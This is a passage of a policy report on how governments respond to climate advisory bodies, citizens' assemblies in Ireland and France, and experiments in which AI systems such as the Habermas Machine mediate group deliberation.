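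The seventh budget, for 2038 to 2042, allows 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or an average of 107 million a year. Britain emitted 407 million tonnes in 2025, so its yearly emissions have to fall by about three quarters.

The government must also have policies capable of meeting the budgets. Each summer the committee reports to Parliament on progress and recommends further steps. Ministers must reply, normally by 15 October, but the law does not require them to agree with anything in the report. The replies are long and can be late. In 2025 the UK government needed about 110 pages of tables just for the recommendations to central departments, and ministers did not answer the June 2022 report until 30 March 2023.

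### Budgets accepted, recommendations declined

Labour, coalition and Conservative governments have set seven carbon budgets in a row at the level the committee recommended. But according to the London School of Economics, the budget for 2023 to 2027 was contentious enough to need an extra review, and in 2016 Parliament ignored advice to count emissions from international shipping. In 2026 ministers asked Parliament to include shipping and aviation from the sixth budget onwards.

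*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) examined every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. All the major parties used its analysis, increasingly over time. Politicians mostly cited the committee to hold the government to account or to ask for stronger policy, and the study found little sign that ministers used it to justify decisions they had already made. An earlier policy brief, *The role of independent bodies in climate governance* (Averchenkova, 2018), attributed the committee's success to careful analysis and frequent contact with Parliament and other interested groups.

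Mentions in debates show that politicians considered the advice, but are weak evidence that it changed their decisions. The government's written replies are better evidence, and they suggest the advice had much less influence. *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) examined the replies to 592 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020. Ministers accepted 23 per cent of them, but only 2 per cent of those in full, or about three recommendations in 12 years. A summary of the research, CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), adds that ministers rejected 47 per cent of the recommendations on cutting emissions and gave non-committal answers to another 31 per cent.

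The same governments accepted nearly every budget but so few recommendations because a budget mostly limits later governments, while following a recommendation may mean spending a department's money next year. It is probably also easier to hide the refusal of a recommendation in a long table than to reject a well-known budget figure just before a parliamentary vote.

Recommendations on adapting to climate change were nearly five times as likely to be accepted if the committee had made them before. CAST advises other advisory bodies to persist, which seems sensible, although the committee may have repeated the recommendations it thought ministers were close to accepting. Ministers were less likely to accept recommendations on buildings and those with numerical targets or dates. An adviser could therefore get more agreement by leaving out targets and dates, but it would then be harder to check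 whether the government had done what it agreed to.

A written acceptance may describe something a department was already planning, and Dudley and colleagues did not check whether anyone carried out the accepted recommendations. Governments' own counts are also more generous. edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* reports that in 2023 ministers said they were partly or fully acting on 85 per cent of the committee's priority recommendations, mainly through existing commitments.

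More than 40 countries now have climate advisory bodies, many with weaker roles. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* cites 2019 research in which the bodies in Austria, Denmark and Finland could advise the government but had no mandate to review its actions. Observers thought the Danish council had little influence. But Denmark also relied more on agreements between political parties, so the council's weaker role may not be the reason for its limited influence.

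### Plans, courts and boilers

Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and its emissions are now half their 1990 level, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the fall since 2008. It is hard to say how much of this the Act caused. The recession that began in 2008 made the early budgets easier to meet, and the price of wind and solar power fell in countries with no such law.

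The next cuts depend more on what people drive and how they heat their homes. Under the Paris Agreement, Britain has promised to cut emissions by 68 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The committee assessed how well the government's plans cover the reductions still needed.

| Committee's assessment of plans for 2030 | Share of required cuts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Credible | 44% | Renewable electricity, electric cars |
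| Some risks | 15% | Lorries, peatland restoration |
| Significant risks | 19% | Heating in existing homes, farming |
| Insufficient | 4% | Heating in public buildings |
| No plan | 17% | |

There are no examples for the missing 17 per cent because the government's plan does not reach the 2030 target, which ministers still say they are committed to.

Campaign groups have used the Act to take ministers to court over their plans. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the plan for the sixth budget was unlawful because it did not show in enough detail how the country would meet the target. The government published a new plan in March 2023. The court ruled against that too in May 2024, partly because the minister had assumed that every policy would work in full. Averchenkova had warned in 2018 of such cases.

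A third plan, published in October 2025, projects slower emissions cuts in transport and buildings than the plan it replaced, partly because earlier progress had been slow and partly because the government had reduced its ambitions. The courts had made ministers explain their plans more fully but had not required them to strengthen their policies.

### The seventh budget and the pledge to repeal

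On 2 June 2026 Miliband (2026), then energy secretary, proposed setting the seventh carbon budget at the level the advisory committee had recommended. The full House of Commons never debated the sixth budget, because a small committee of MPs dealt with it. Cooper (2026) reports in *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget* that ministers agreed to a half-day debate on the seventh.

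The Commons approved the budget on 24 June by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that every Conservative and every member of the right-wing party Reform UK who took part voted against it. The day before, the House of Lords had voted by 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about higher energy prices and other costs, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), but the statement did not stop the budget.

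In the Lords debate, which Westminster Brief's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) reproduces, the minister said that accepting the committee's target did not mean adopting the committee's way of reaching it. Critics had pointed to the committee's assumption that people would eat less meat, and the minister replied that the government would not tell people how to live. One opponent complained that the government could satisfy the law with a "probably completely fictional" plan. That is too strong, given the two court rulings, but ministers do have a lot of freedom in how they reach a target.

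The main threat to the committee is now the loss of the cross-party agreement that created it. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May* (Wingate, 2025) reports that Theresa May, whose government had put net zero into law, called this a "catastrophic mistake". Reform UK, which was leading the polls at the time, had also promised to drop net zero.

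The split weakens the duty to respond even while the Act remains in force. Publicly ignoring the committee hurts a minister politically if the opposition will use it as evidence of failure, as MPs of all parties did up to 2018. Now the opposition may attack a minister who rejects some of the committee's advice for accepting too much of it.

### Does the Act tie the hands of elected governments?

The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the Act puts energy policy in the hands of an unelected committee that is not accountable for the economy or people's bills. *The Climate Change Committee is no longer just an advisory body* (2021), from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, had already objected to the committee's growing reach into the economy and people's way of life.

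Defenders of the Act reply that the committee decides nothing. Ministers propose the budgets, Parliament votes on them, and governments have turned down most of the recommendations. Carbon Brief also points out that Cameron's Conservatives wanted to give an independent body the power to adjust targets, and a Labour government refused.

This answers the complaint about the committee well, but the complaint about the targets less well. A minister in 2038 will have to work within a limit that MPs approved in 2026, and opponents will be able to sue if the plan for meeting it is inadequate. The law does not prescribe any policy, but a tight enough limit rules out many. The Conservative briefing also objects to court challenges against a railway, a runway and a roads programme. The sources it cites show that all three challenges failed, though even a failed challenge can cost money and delay a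 project.

A later Parliament can remove these limits by repealing the Act with a simple majority, as the Conservatives propose. The Act therefore makes it harder for a government to abandon a long-term aim quietly, but it cannot stop one that has the votes and is willing to do so openly. People who think elected governments are always tempted to postpone dealing with climate change see this added difficulty as the purpose of the law. The objection seems strongest where Parliament itself paid little attention, as when it passed the sixth budget without a full Commons debate.

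### Advisers that legislatures removed

The US Congress closed one of its own advisory bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment, without repealing the law that created it. Congress had set up the office in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. The office worked on subjects that congressional committees asked about, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It produced about 750 reports, which usually set out options without recommending one, and nobody in Congress had to reply to them.

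Republicans won control of both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The office cost only about $20 million a year, but few voters would miss it. Some members complained that its reports took too long, and some conservatives still resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed in September 1995. The law that established it is still in force. Congress has since given some of its work to the GAO, Congress's auditors.

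Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and chose a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from government bodies and comment on bills that would affect people not yet born. He could also ask a parliamentary committee for time to prepare an opinion, and the threat of delay gave the commission some bargaining power. Members of parliament came to think the commission interfered too much and cost too much. They appointed no successor when Shoham's term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post.

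In Hungary, the commissioner for future generations was an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies. Parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp to the post in 2008. He could investigate threats to the environment, comment on draft laws and go to court. Then a new government with a two-thirds majority wrote a new constitution, which merged the separate ombudsmen into one office from 2012. The commissioner for future generations became a deputy in that office, with fewer staff and little power to act alone.

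Israel and Hungary are weak evidence that advisers survive longer if they have less power to get in the way. The American office had almost no power and took great care to be neutral, but Congress still closed it. The Hungarian government was reorganising many institutions at once and may not have been targeting its advisers in particular. All three cases are also well-known failures, so they reveal little about how often such bodies last.

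The Climate Change Committee has somewhat better protection, because abolishing it would take an Act of Parliament and a public argument. But ministers can weaken it more quietly, since they control its budget and appoint its members. Averchenkova warned about budget cuts and slow appointments in 2018. After Lord Deben stepped down as chairman in 2023, the committee had only an interim chair for about two years.

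### What the Welsh commissioner can compel

In Wales, the duty to respond covers the long term in general. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, public bodies such as councils, health boards and the Welsh government must set objectives that serve seven broad goals, including a healthier and a more equal Wales, and must take account of the long-term effects of what they do. A commissioner with a seven-year term advises them and can review how they make decisions.

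After a review, the commissioner can make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to reach the same result. It must also publish its response. The commissioner cannot fine a public body or overturn its decision.

Supporters of the law often cite the Welsh government's plan for a motorway around Newport, which would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner argued against it. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited harm to the environment, but he also said that the government could not justify the cost, and that reason would have been enough by itself. The commissioner's arguments may have helped, but they were not tested against a government that wanted to build the road and could afford it.

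The courts have not given the Welsh law much force either. When campaigners tried to use it in 2019 to stop a council closing a school, a High Court judge refused to hear the case and described the law as deliberately vague and aspirational. British ministers lost in court over carbon budgets partly because a budget is a number, and a judge can check whether the plan meets it. Courts have no similar test for whether a council has given enough weight to people who will be alive in 2060, so the council can publish reasons that are hard to fault and carry on as before.

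## Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and France

Critics of Britain's Climate Change Committee complain that nobody elected its experts. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people give the advice instead. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that the group roughly mirrors the population. The members then hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. In 2020 the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* described close to 300 assemblies and similar processes. DemNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026) puts the number at more than 1,000.

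### How an assembly works

The lottery usually has two stages. Organisers first invite a large number of people at random, and most decline or never reply. They then draw a group from those who accept, matching the population in age, sex, region and sometimes education. This corrects for some, but not all, of the differences between people who accept and people who refuse. Someone willing to give up several weekends to discuss policy is probably more interested in politics than a neighbour of the same age and education.

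The members hear from experts, and often from campaigners on each side, and can question them. They then talk in small groups, where a facilitator tries to make sure everyone gets to speak. Finally, they draft and vote on recommendations. In most countries their recommendations are only advice. The process is slow and expensive, which is one reason for the interest in AI mediation.

Whoever runs the assembly can influence the result by choosing the question and the speakers. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, notes that people asked for solutions to climate change are unlikely to recommend doing less about it. Members often change their minds during an assembly. Supporters attribute this to learning and discussion, while critics suspect one-sided evidence or pressure to agree.

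### Ireland's referendums on marriage and abortion

Irish politicians cannot change the constitution without a referendum, so the next step is clear if an assembly proposes an amendment. The Constitutional Convention, which began work in 2012, had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In April 2013, 79 per cent of its members voted for same-sex marriage. The government had promised to respond to each of the convention's reports within four months, and it agreed to hold a referendum. In May 2015, 62 per cent of voters voted yes. No special parliamentary committee considered the proposal, but the convention's 33 politicians could argue for it in their own parties.

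A 1983 amendment to Ireland's constitution gave a fetus a right to life equal to that of the pregnant woman. A new assembly of 99 citizens, with a judge as chair and no politicians, spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64 per cent of the members who voted supported abortion without restriction as to the reason. According to *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (Glennon, 2024), an all-party committee then broadly endorsed the assembly's proposals, and the government told voters what law it would pass if they agreed to change the constitution. In May 2018, 66 per cent voted for the change.

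The match between 64 and 66 per cent, which Glennon calls striking, was partly luck. Even a perfectly random sample of 99 people has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and the members had heard far more evidence than most voters. It is also hard to say how much the assembly changed. Glennon thinks the public already wanted a more liberal law, and Pfeffer writes that politicians knew the law had to change but feared a backlash. The assembly probably helped most by producing a detailed proposal and giving politicians some evidence that voters would accept it.

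Other Irish proposals did worse. The table shows six referendums that followed an assembly or the convention.

| Date | Proposal | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | 62% |
| May 2015 | Lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 | 27% |
| May 2018 | Remove the constitutional ban on abortion | 66% |
| October 2018 | Remove the offence of blasphemy | 65% |
| March 2024 | Widen the definition of the family | 32% |
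| March 2024 | Replace the clause on women's duties in the home | 26% |

Voters decided on same-sex marriage and the minimum age for presidents on the same day, after one convention had recommended both changes. They evidently judged each proposal separately. Some recommendations were never put to voters, including one for fixed-term parliaments.

### The failed referendums of 2024

The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality met from January 2020 to April 2021, mostly online because of the pandemic, according to Mehr Demokratie's *"No" in referendums on gender equality*. It made 45 recommendations on subjects ranging from domestic violence to women in politics. One was to replace a 1937 clause in the constitution that refers to women's "duties in the home" with neutral wording that would oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and in the wider community.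 A parliamentary committee backed this in December 2022.

The government's version said only that the state would "strive to support" care, and it covered only care within families. Glennon thinks the government was trying to avoid a duty that a court could enforce. Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, said he was not sure the assembly's wording was any stronger (The Irish Times, *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens' Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment*, 2024). A separate amendment would have extended the constitution's protection of the family to "other durable relationships".

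A newspaper poll a week before the vote had indicated that both amendments would pass, according to Democracy International. Instead, 67.7 per cent of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9 per cent rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4 per cent.

The weaker wording lost the government some votes. An official of the National Women's Council told The Journal (2024) that some people had voted no because they wanted the change to go further. But the wording on care does not explain why the family amendment also failed. Opponents of that amendment asked what counted as a durable relationship, and the government had no clear answer. CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage* also blames a short campaign, since ministers published the wording only in December 2023. Other voters opposed the changes themselves. Nobody knows whether the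 assembly's wording would have passed.

### The French climate convention

In late 2018 a planned rise in fuel tax set off the "yellow vest" protests in France. President Emmanuel Macron dropped the increase and later announced a citizens' convention on climate, with 150 members and a budget of €5.4 million, Grist reports. The members had to find ways of cutting emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". According to CESE, the public council that organised the convention, they worked for more than eight months and delivered their proposals on 21 June 2020. Their 460-page report contained 149 proposals, which did not include a carbon tax.

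Lawyers helped the members of the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat write proposals that could become law. Macron had promised to send the proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations. In a statement, the members took "without filter" to mean that the government would neither reword nor adapt their proposals. They also recognised that parliament would have a say, and a president cannot promise how parliament will vote.

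On 29 June Macron rejected three proposals: a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the constitution's preamble. O'Grady (2020) reported that he had agreed to push for the other 146. Ministries then drafted a climate bill, and industry groups lobbied to weaken it. A committee of the Assemblée nationale (2021) began its work on the bill by hearing members of the convention, and the law passed in August 2021.

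The proposal on domestic flights is a typical example. The convention wanted to end flights by 2025 on routes where the train takes less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, which in practice ended flights on three routes. The convention also wanted to make "ecocide", or severe damage to the environment, a serious crime, but parliament created a lesser offence. Macron had promised a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, but it never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the text. At their last meeting, in February 2021, the members rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

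### Four counts of the same proposals

Counts of how many proposals the French government adopted range from hardly any to nearly all. In a 2021 count cited in *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022), the political scientist Dimitri Courant found that the government had rejected more than half. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that it had carried out most of them in some form.

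| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Macron, 2020 | Proposals he agreed to take forward | 146 of 149 |
| Courant, 2021 | The government's response | 53% rejected, 37% modified |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | Proposals carried out | 20% as proposed, 51% modified |
| Pfeffer, 2026 | Proposals that changed policy | About one third |

Macron counted promises, while Courant's count came before governments adopted more measures in the following years. How modified proposals are counted matters even more. France has carried out 71 per cent of the proposals if modified versions such as the flight ban are included, but only 20 per cent if proposals must be adopted in their original form. Pfeffer's figure is lower than 71 per cent partly because it leaves out measures that the government would have taken anyway.

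All four counts give minor and major proposals equal weight. Réseau Action Climat, a campaign group, avoided this in *Les annonces d'Emmanuel Macron passées au crible des marqueurs de la reprise* (2020) by judging Macron's response against the 14 proposals it considered most important for emissions and social justice. This is a better guide to the effect on emissions, but campaigners chose which proposals to include.

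Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. Detailed drafting saves officials work. The finding about detail is compatible with British ministers' reluctance to accept climate advice with targets or dates, because a proposal can be detailed without containing either.

### How often governments carry out recommendations

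Older international figures look encouraging, but they don't show what governments would have done without the advice. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites OECD data on 55 assemblies and similar processes. Governments had carried out all of the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50%, and none in about 10%. The OECD had outcomes for only a fraction of the cases it collected, and organisers may be more willing to report good results. A study of 39 participation processes in Spain found full implementation in only about 10% of cases and partial implementation in about 80%.

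Pfeffer and several colleagues studied 488 recommendations by climate assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the city-state of Berlin. They compared each recommendation with existing policy and plans, using more than 400 documents and 76 interviews and surveys of experts, including ministry officials. They then judged what would have happened if the assembly had never met.

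In France, about one recommendation in three had changed policy, often in a weaker form. Two of the other assemblies had very little effect and three had none. Governments or parliaments had ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations that had no effect. The other four in ten added little to what was already planned. Two thirds of the members' recommendations went further than government policy, and only one was less ambitious.

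Judgements about what would otherwise have happened are uncertain, and all six assemblies dealt with climate change in western Europe. Assemblies may do better in other settings. WRI's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* found that climate assemblies had more influence on local than on national government. A study for the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies (2026) cites the German-speaking Community of Belgium as an example of a permanent system with tangible effects. A standing council of citizens there chooses the assemblies' subjects, and parliament must debate and answer their recommendations. However, the community has only about 80,000 people, so politicians and assembly members are much closer than in France.

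### Why some assemblies had more effect

Abortion was a single question, and by the time of the referendum voters were choosing between the existing ban and a law they could read. The assembly on gender equality had to cover a whole field. A broad remit can also weaken a recommendation's standing. Climate Assembly UK had so much to discuss that its members split into groups by topic, and Pfeffer cites research which found that officials then doubted whether one group's recommendation represented the whole assembly.

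A narrow question does not help if no one has to respond to the answer. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee was already expected to take up the abortion proposals, and the constitution required a referendum. Germany's climate assembly was a private initiative with no formal link to parliament or government. According to Pfeffer and Newig's *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, it tried to influence coalition talks after an election but reported too late. Britain's assembly worked for parliamentary committees, and the government had never agreed to act on its advice. In France, the next step depended on a president's promise, which drew so much press attention that breaking it would have been embarrassing.

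Politicians also have to want an assembly's help. Many Irish leaders thought a decision on abortion was necessary but politically dangerous. An assembly and a referendum let them share the responsibility. Macron needed a climate policy that would not bring the yellow vests back onto the streets. In Austria, by contrast, the parties in the governing coalition disagreed about the assembly itself.

The interests at stake may matter as much as any of this. Same-sex marriage and abortion provoked strong moral opposition, but no large industry stood to lose from either. When Ireland's 99 citizens went on to discuss climate change, they voted for higher carbon taxes, and the government later planned to quadruple the tax by 2030. They also voted by 89 per cent to tax emissions from farming, but the parliamentary committee that reviewed their work did not support this. The Green European Journal notes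 that farming has great economic and cultural weight in Ireland. The quality of the assembly is unlikely to explain the difference, because the procedure and most of the members were the same as for abortion.

These conditions tend to occur together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. A government that wants political cover for a decision is also likely to ask a narrow question and plan what to do with the answer. Pfeffer concludes that politicians influence assemblies more often than assemblies influence politicians. This is discouraging for anyone hoping an assembly will force an unwilling government to act. The Irish successes are more encouraging. Abortion and marriage were mainly disputes about values, so these cases show that governments can act on conclusions about values, at least when much of the public already leans that way.

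### Do people outside the assembly accept its conclusions?

Very few people take part in a national assembly, so its legitimacy depends on people who were not there, many of whom hardly know it exists. Awareness was unusually high in Ireland, where about two thirds of voters in one survey had heard of the assembly that discussed abortion, and around half could identify basic features such as the selection of members by lottery.

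Germann and colleagues used this familiarity in an experiment with 1,309 Irish adults. They asked each person whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Participants then read an invented story in which the final decision went against their opinion. Some versions had no assembly, while in others an assembly had recommended the decision, or had recommended the opposite and been overruled. The versions also differed in whether parliament or a referendum had decided. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

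| Change in average rating | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice prevailed, compared with no assembly | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Assembly that was overruled, compared with no assembly | +0.5 | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Referendum, compared with parliament | +1.5 | +1.2 |

An assembly therefore made a decision somewhat easier for the losers to accept, but only if its advice prevailed. A referendum helped more. Acceptance rose mainly among people with little trust in politicians. Everyone in the experiment lost, so an assembly whose advice prevailed had always disagreed with the participant. Some people may therefore have accepted the decision because well-informed fellow citizens had come to the opposite view, and not because the government had listened to the assembly.

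Overruling the assembly did no measurable harm in Ireland, but it did in an experiment by Van Dijk and Lefevere, in which 3,102 Belgians read about an invented assembly on transport. A government that fully adopted the assembly's advice tended to get more political support than one that decided alone, and a government that adopted none of it tended to get less. Their measure of support included opinions of the government itself, whereas the Irish questions were about a single decision. People may accept a decision and still resent a government that asked for advice and ignored it.

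Pfeffer and colleagues tested whether an assembly can persuade people that its conclusion is right, using endorsements of a carbon tax in the United States and Germany. When the tax was costly, at about $50 a month per household in the American version, an assembly's endorsement raised support. But endorsements from the government and from environmental groups worked about as well, and one from scientists had the largest average effect. For a tax that would benefit poorer households at the expense of richer ones, endorsements increased both support and opposition.

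Explaining how assemblies work seems to help only a little. In Pfeffer's experiments, extra information about an assembly raised its credibility and persuasiveness by at most 0.16 standard deviations. An American study, *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, found that people were on average unsure about such bodies or leaned towards distrust, and that details of the design did not make them seem more legitimate. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) found that the public in the United States, Ireland and Finland was also very reluctant to give assemblies binding power.

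According to *"Co-construction" in Deliberative Democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), the members of the French convention reached a consensus among themselves but did not win much support from the wider public. Journalists, campaigners and opposition politicians could compare each government decision with the promise of "without filter". This pressure helped to get proposals adopted, but it also hurt the convention's reputation by convincing much of the public that the government had ignored it, although no other assembly in Pfeffer's comparison had nearly as much effect on policy.

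## Experiments in which AI helped people deliberate or gave moral advice

A citizens' assembly takes several weekends, and only about a hundred people can take part. In AI mediation, an AI system drafts statements that members of a group could endorse despite their different views. This might open such discussions to many more people at little cost. Researchers have tried it with thousands of volunteers. Other researchers have studied whether people would join a discussion that AI helps to run, whether they would accept the result if they lost, and whether they follow moral advice from AI.

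### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory. The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that laws are legitimate if the people they bind could agree to them after a free and equal exchange of reasons.

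A session begins with a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Up to five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion and their reasons. The rest of the session has five steps:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements for the group, each combining the opinions in a different way.
2. A second model, called the reward model, predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
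3. The machine combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and sends the most successful candidates to the group.
4. The members rank these statements themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
5. The machine uses the critiques to write new candidates and holds another simulated election. The members rank the revised statements and say whether they prefer the new winner to the old one.

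One question takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to each other.

The machine can combine the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on how large the victories were. In the invented example below, five people rank three statements about the voting age.

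| Invented rankings | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | Lower it for all elections | Lower it for local elections | Keep it at 18 |
| Carla | Lower it for local elections | Lower it for all elections | Keep it at 18 |
| David and Ella | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections | Lower it for all elections |

Lowering the age for local elections wins because it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, although only Carla puts it first. David and Ella don't get what they want, but without their votes, lowering the age for all elections would win by two to one.

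Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, attribute the machine's success mainly to this simulated election. The election depends heavily on the reward model, because the model's predictions serve as the votes. The researchers trained this model on rankings by earlier participants, and it predicted better than a much larger general-purpose model of the time. But language models can be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so the machine might get those people's votes wrong more often.

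### The machine against human mediators

The researchers ran the experiments in Britain with 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's in 56 per cent of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

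A preference of 56 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected if the statements were equally good. The researchers had also given the role of human mediator to ordinary participants, not trained facilitators. A professional might have written better statements, and would normally also talk to the people in dispute. The machine's speed is harder to match, since it needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. Its developers consider speed, fairness and the prospect of working with larger groups more important than any superiority over human mediators.

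Groups were less divided after a session with the machine, but not after people had only shared their opinions with each other. The researchers found the same when they repeated the experiment with a group chosen to represent the British population. They measured opinions at the end of the session, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

A machine that looks for wide agreement could easily ignore minorities. The researchers checked this by converting the texts into numbers representing their meaning and measuring how close each group statement was to each member's opinion. The first statements gave minority views about as much weight as their share of the group, and the revised statements gave them more. Human and machine statements did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position, though the machine's presented the majority position better. Giving a minority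 extra weight may help a group agree, but it is also a decision about fairness that nobody in the group made. The operators could change that weight by using a different rule to count the votes.

### Larger groups and absent participants

Tessler and colleagues hope that AI mediation can ease a problem that the political scientist James Fishkin described. It is hard for a democracy to have mass participation, an equal say for everyone and careful discussion all at once. For example, an election gives everyone a vote but doesn't require any discussion, and an assembly allows plenty of discussion but only among a few people.

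The researchers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody. Residents could check the statements at each level for views that nobody had expressed, which hardly anyone could do with a single summary of 1,000 opinions. The experiments did not test this arrangement. The researchers warn that a statement many people can endorse may have very little content, and that participants might misstate their opinions to sway the result.

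They cite the American rules for allocating donor kidneys as an example of what public deliberation can achieve. After consultations with experts, patients and campaigners, a new formula that weighs ten factors replaced the old one, but the process took 20 years. An AI mediator might have shortened the consultations, but it is less clear that it would have sped up adopting and implementing the new rules.

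Even with an AI mediator, participants have to read, write and come back for the next round. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where people can leave this to AI agents. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins discussions by itself, writes an opinion for the user, and ranks the statements that it and other agents propose. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 discussions.

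The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike, especially when the agents had not first interviewed their users about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions written from the agents' notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents short of information give the opinions their language model would produce anyway.

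Users can correct their agents at any time, and the site sends a weekly email with something to check. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The figures don't show whether the others were content with what their agents wrote or never looked at it.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with AI models as judges. The method that best represented the agents' views produced rather vague statements. Statements specific enough for a policymaker to use were less likely to feel like everyone's own. This is a problem for anyone who wants a government to act on the result, because French ministers responded better to the climate convention's detailed proposals.

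In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents of this kind in a controlled experiment. They asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets for AI safety among four priorities. Each person tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to the discussion instead, and giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

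The researchers report that sending an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between using the single AI system and people taking part themselves, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent matches only one of their three measures of satisfaction, and the same calculation gives about 58 and 40 per cent for the other two. People preferred taking part themselves, but that discussion was also with AI agents, so the experiment did not compare sending an agent with anything like an assembly. When asked to compare sending an agent with talking to other humans, participants were evenly split.

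Before recruiting people, Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write more or cooperate less. Anyone who learned this could instruct their agent to do the same. Of the human participants, 80 per cent said they were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

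### Who would agree to join

The participants in these experiments had already signed up, so the results leave out anyone whom the idea of AI would have put off. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied the decision to join. In February 2025 they showed each of 1,850 German adults six short descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. AI did the task in three of the descriptions, chosen at random, and a human did it in the other three.

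Respondents were willing to take part 47.4 per cent of the time when a human did the task and 40.0 per cent of the time when AI did it. The share who expected a good discussion fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". If people behaved as they answered, organisers who switched to AI would lose about one in six potential participants.

The penalty was larger among respondents who saw AI as a risk to society, and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or thought it could have humanlike qualities. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Organisers of an assembly rarely know what the people on their list think of AI, so they could not correct for these differences in the lottery. If sceptics stayed away, the group could look representative but still be friendlier to AI than the public is. This would be especially damaging if the group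 was discussing what role AI should have.

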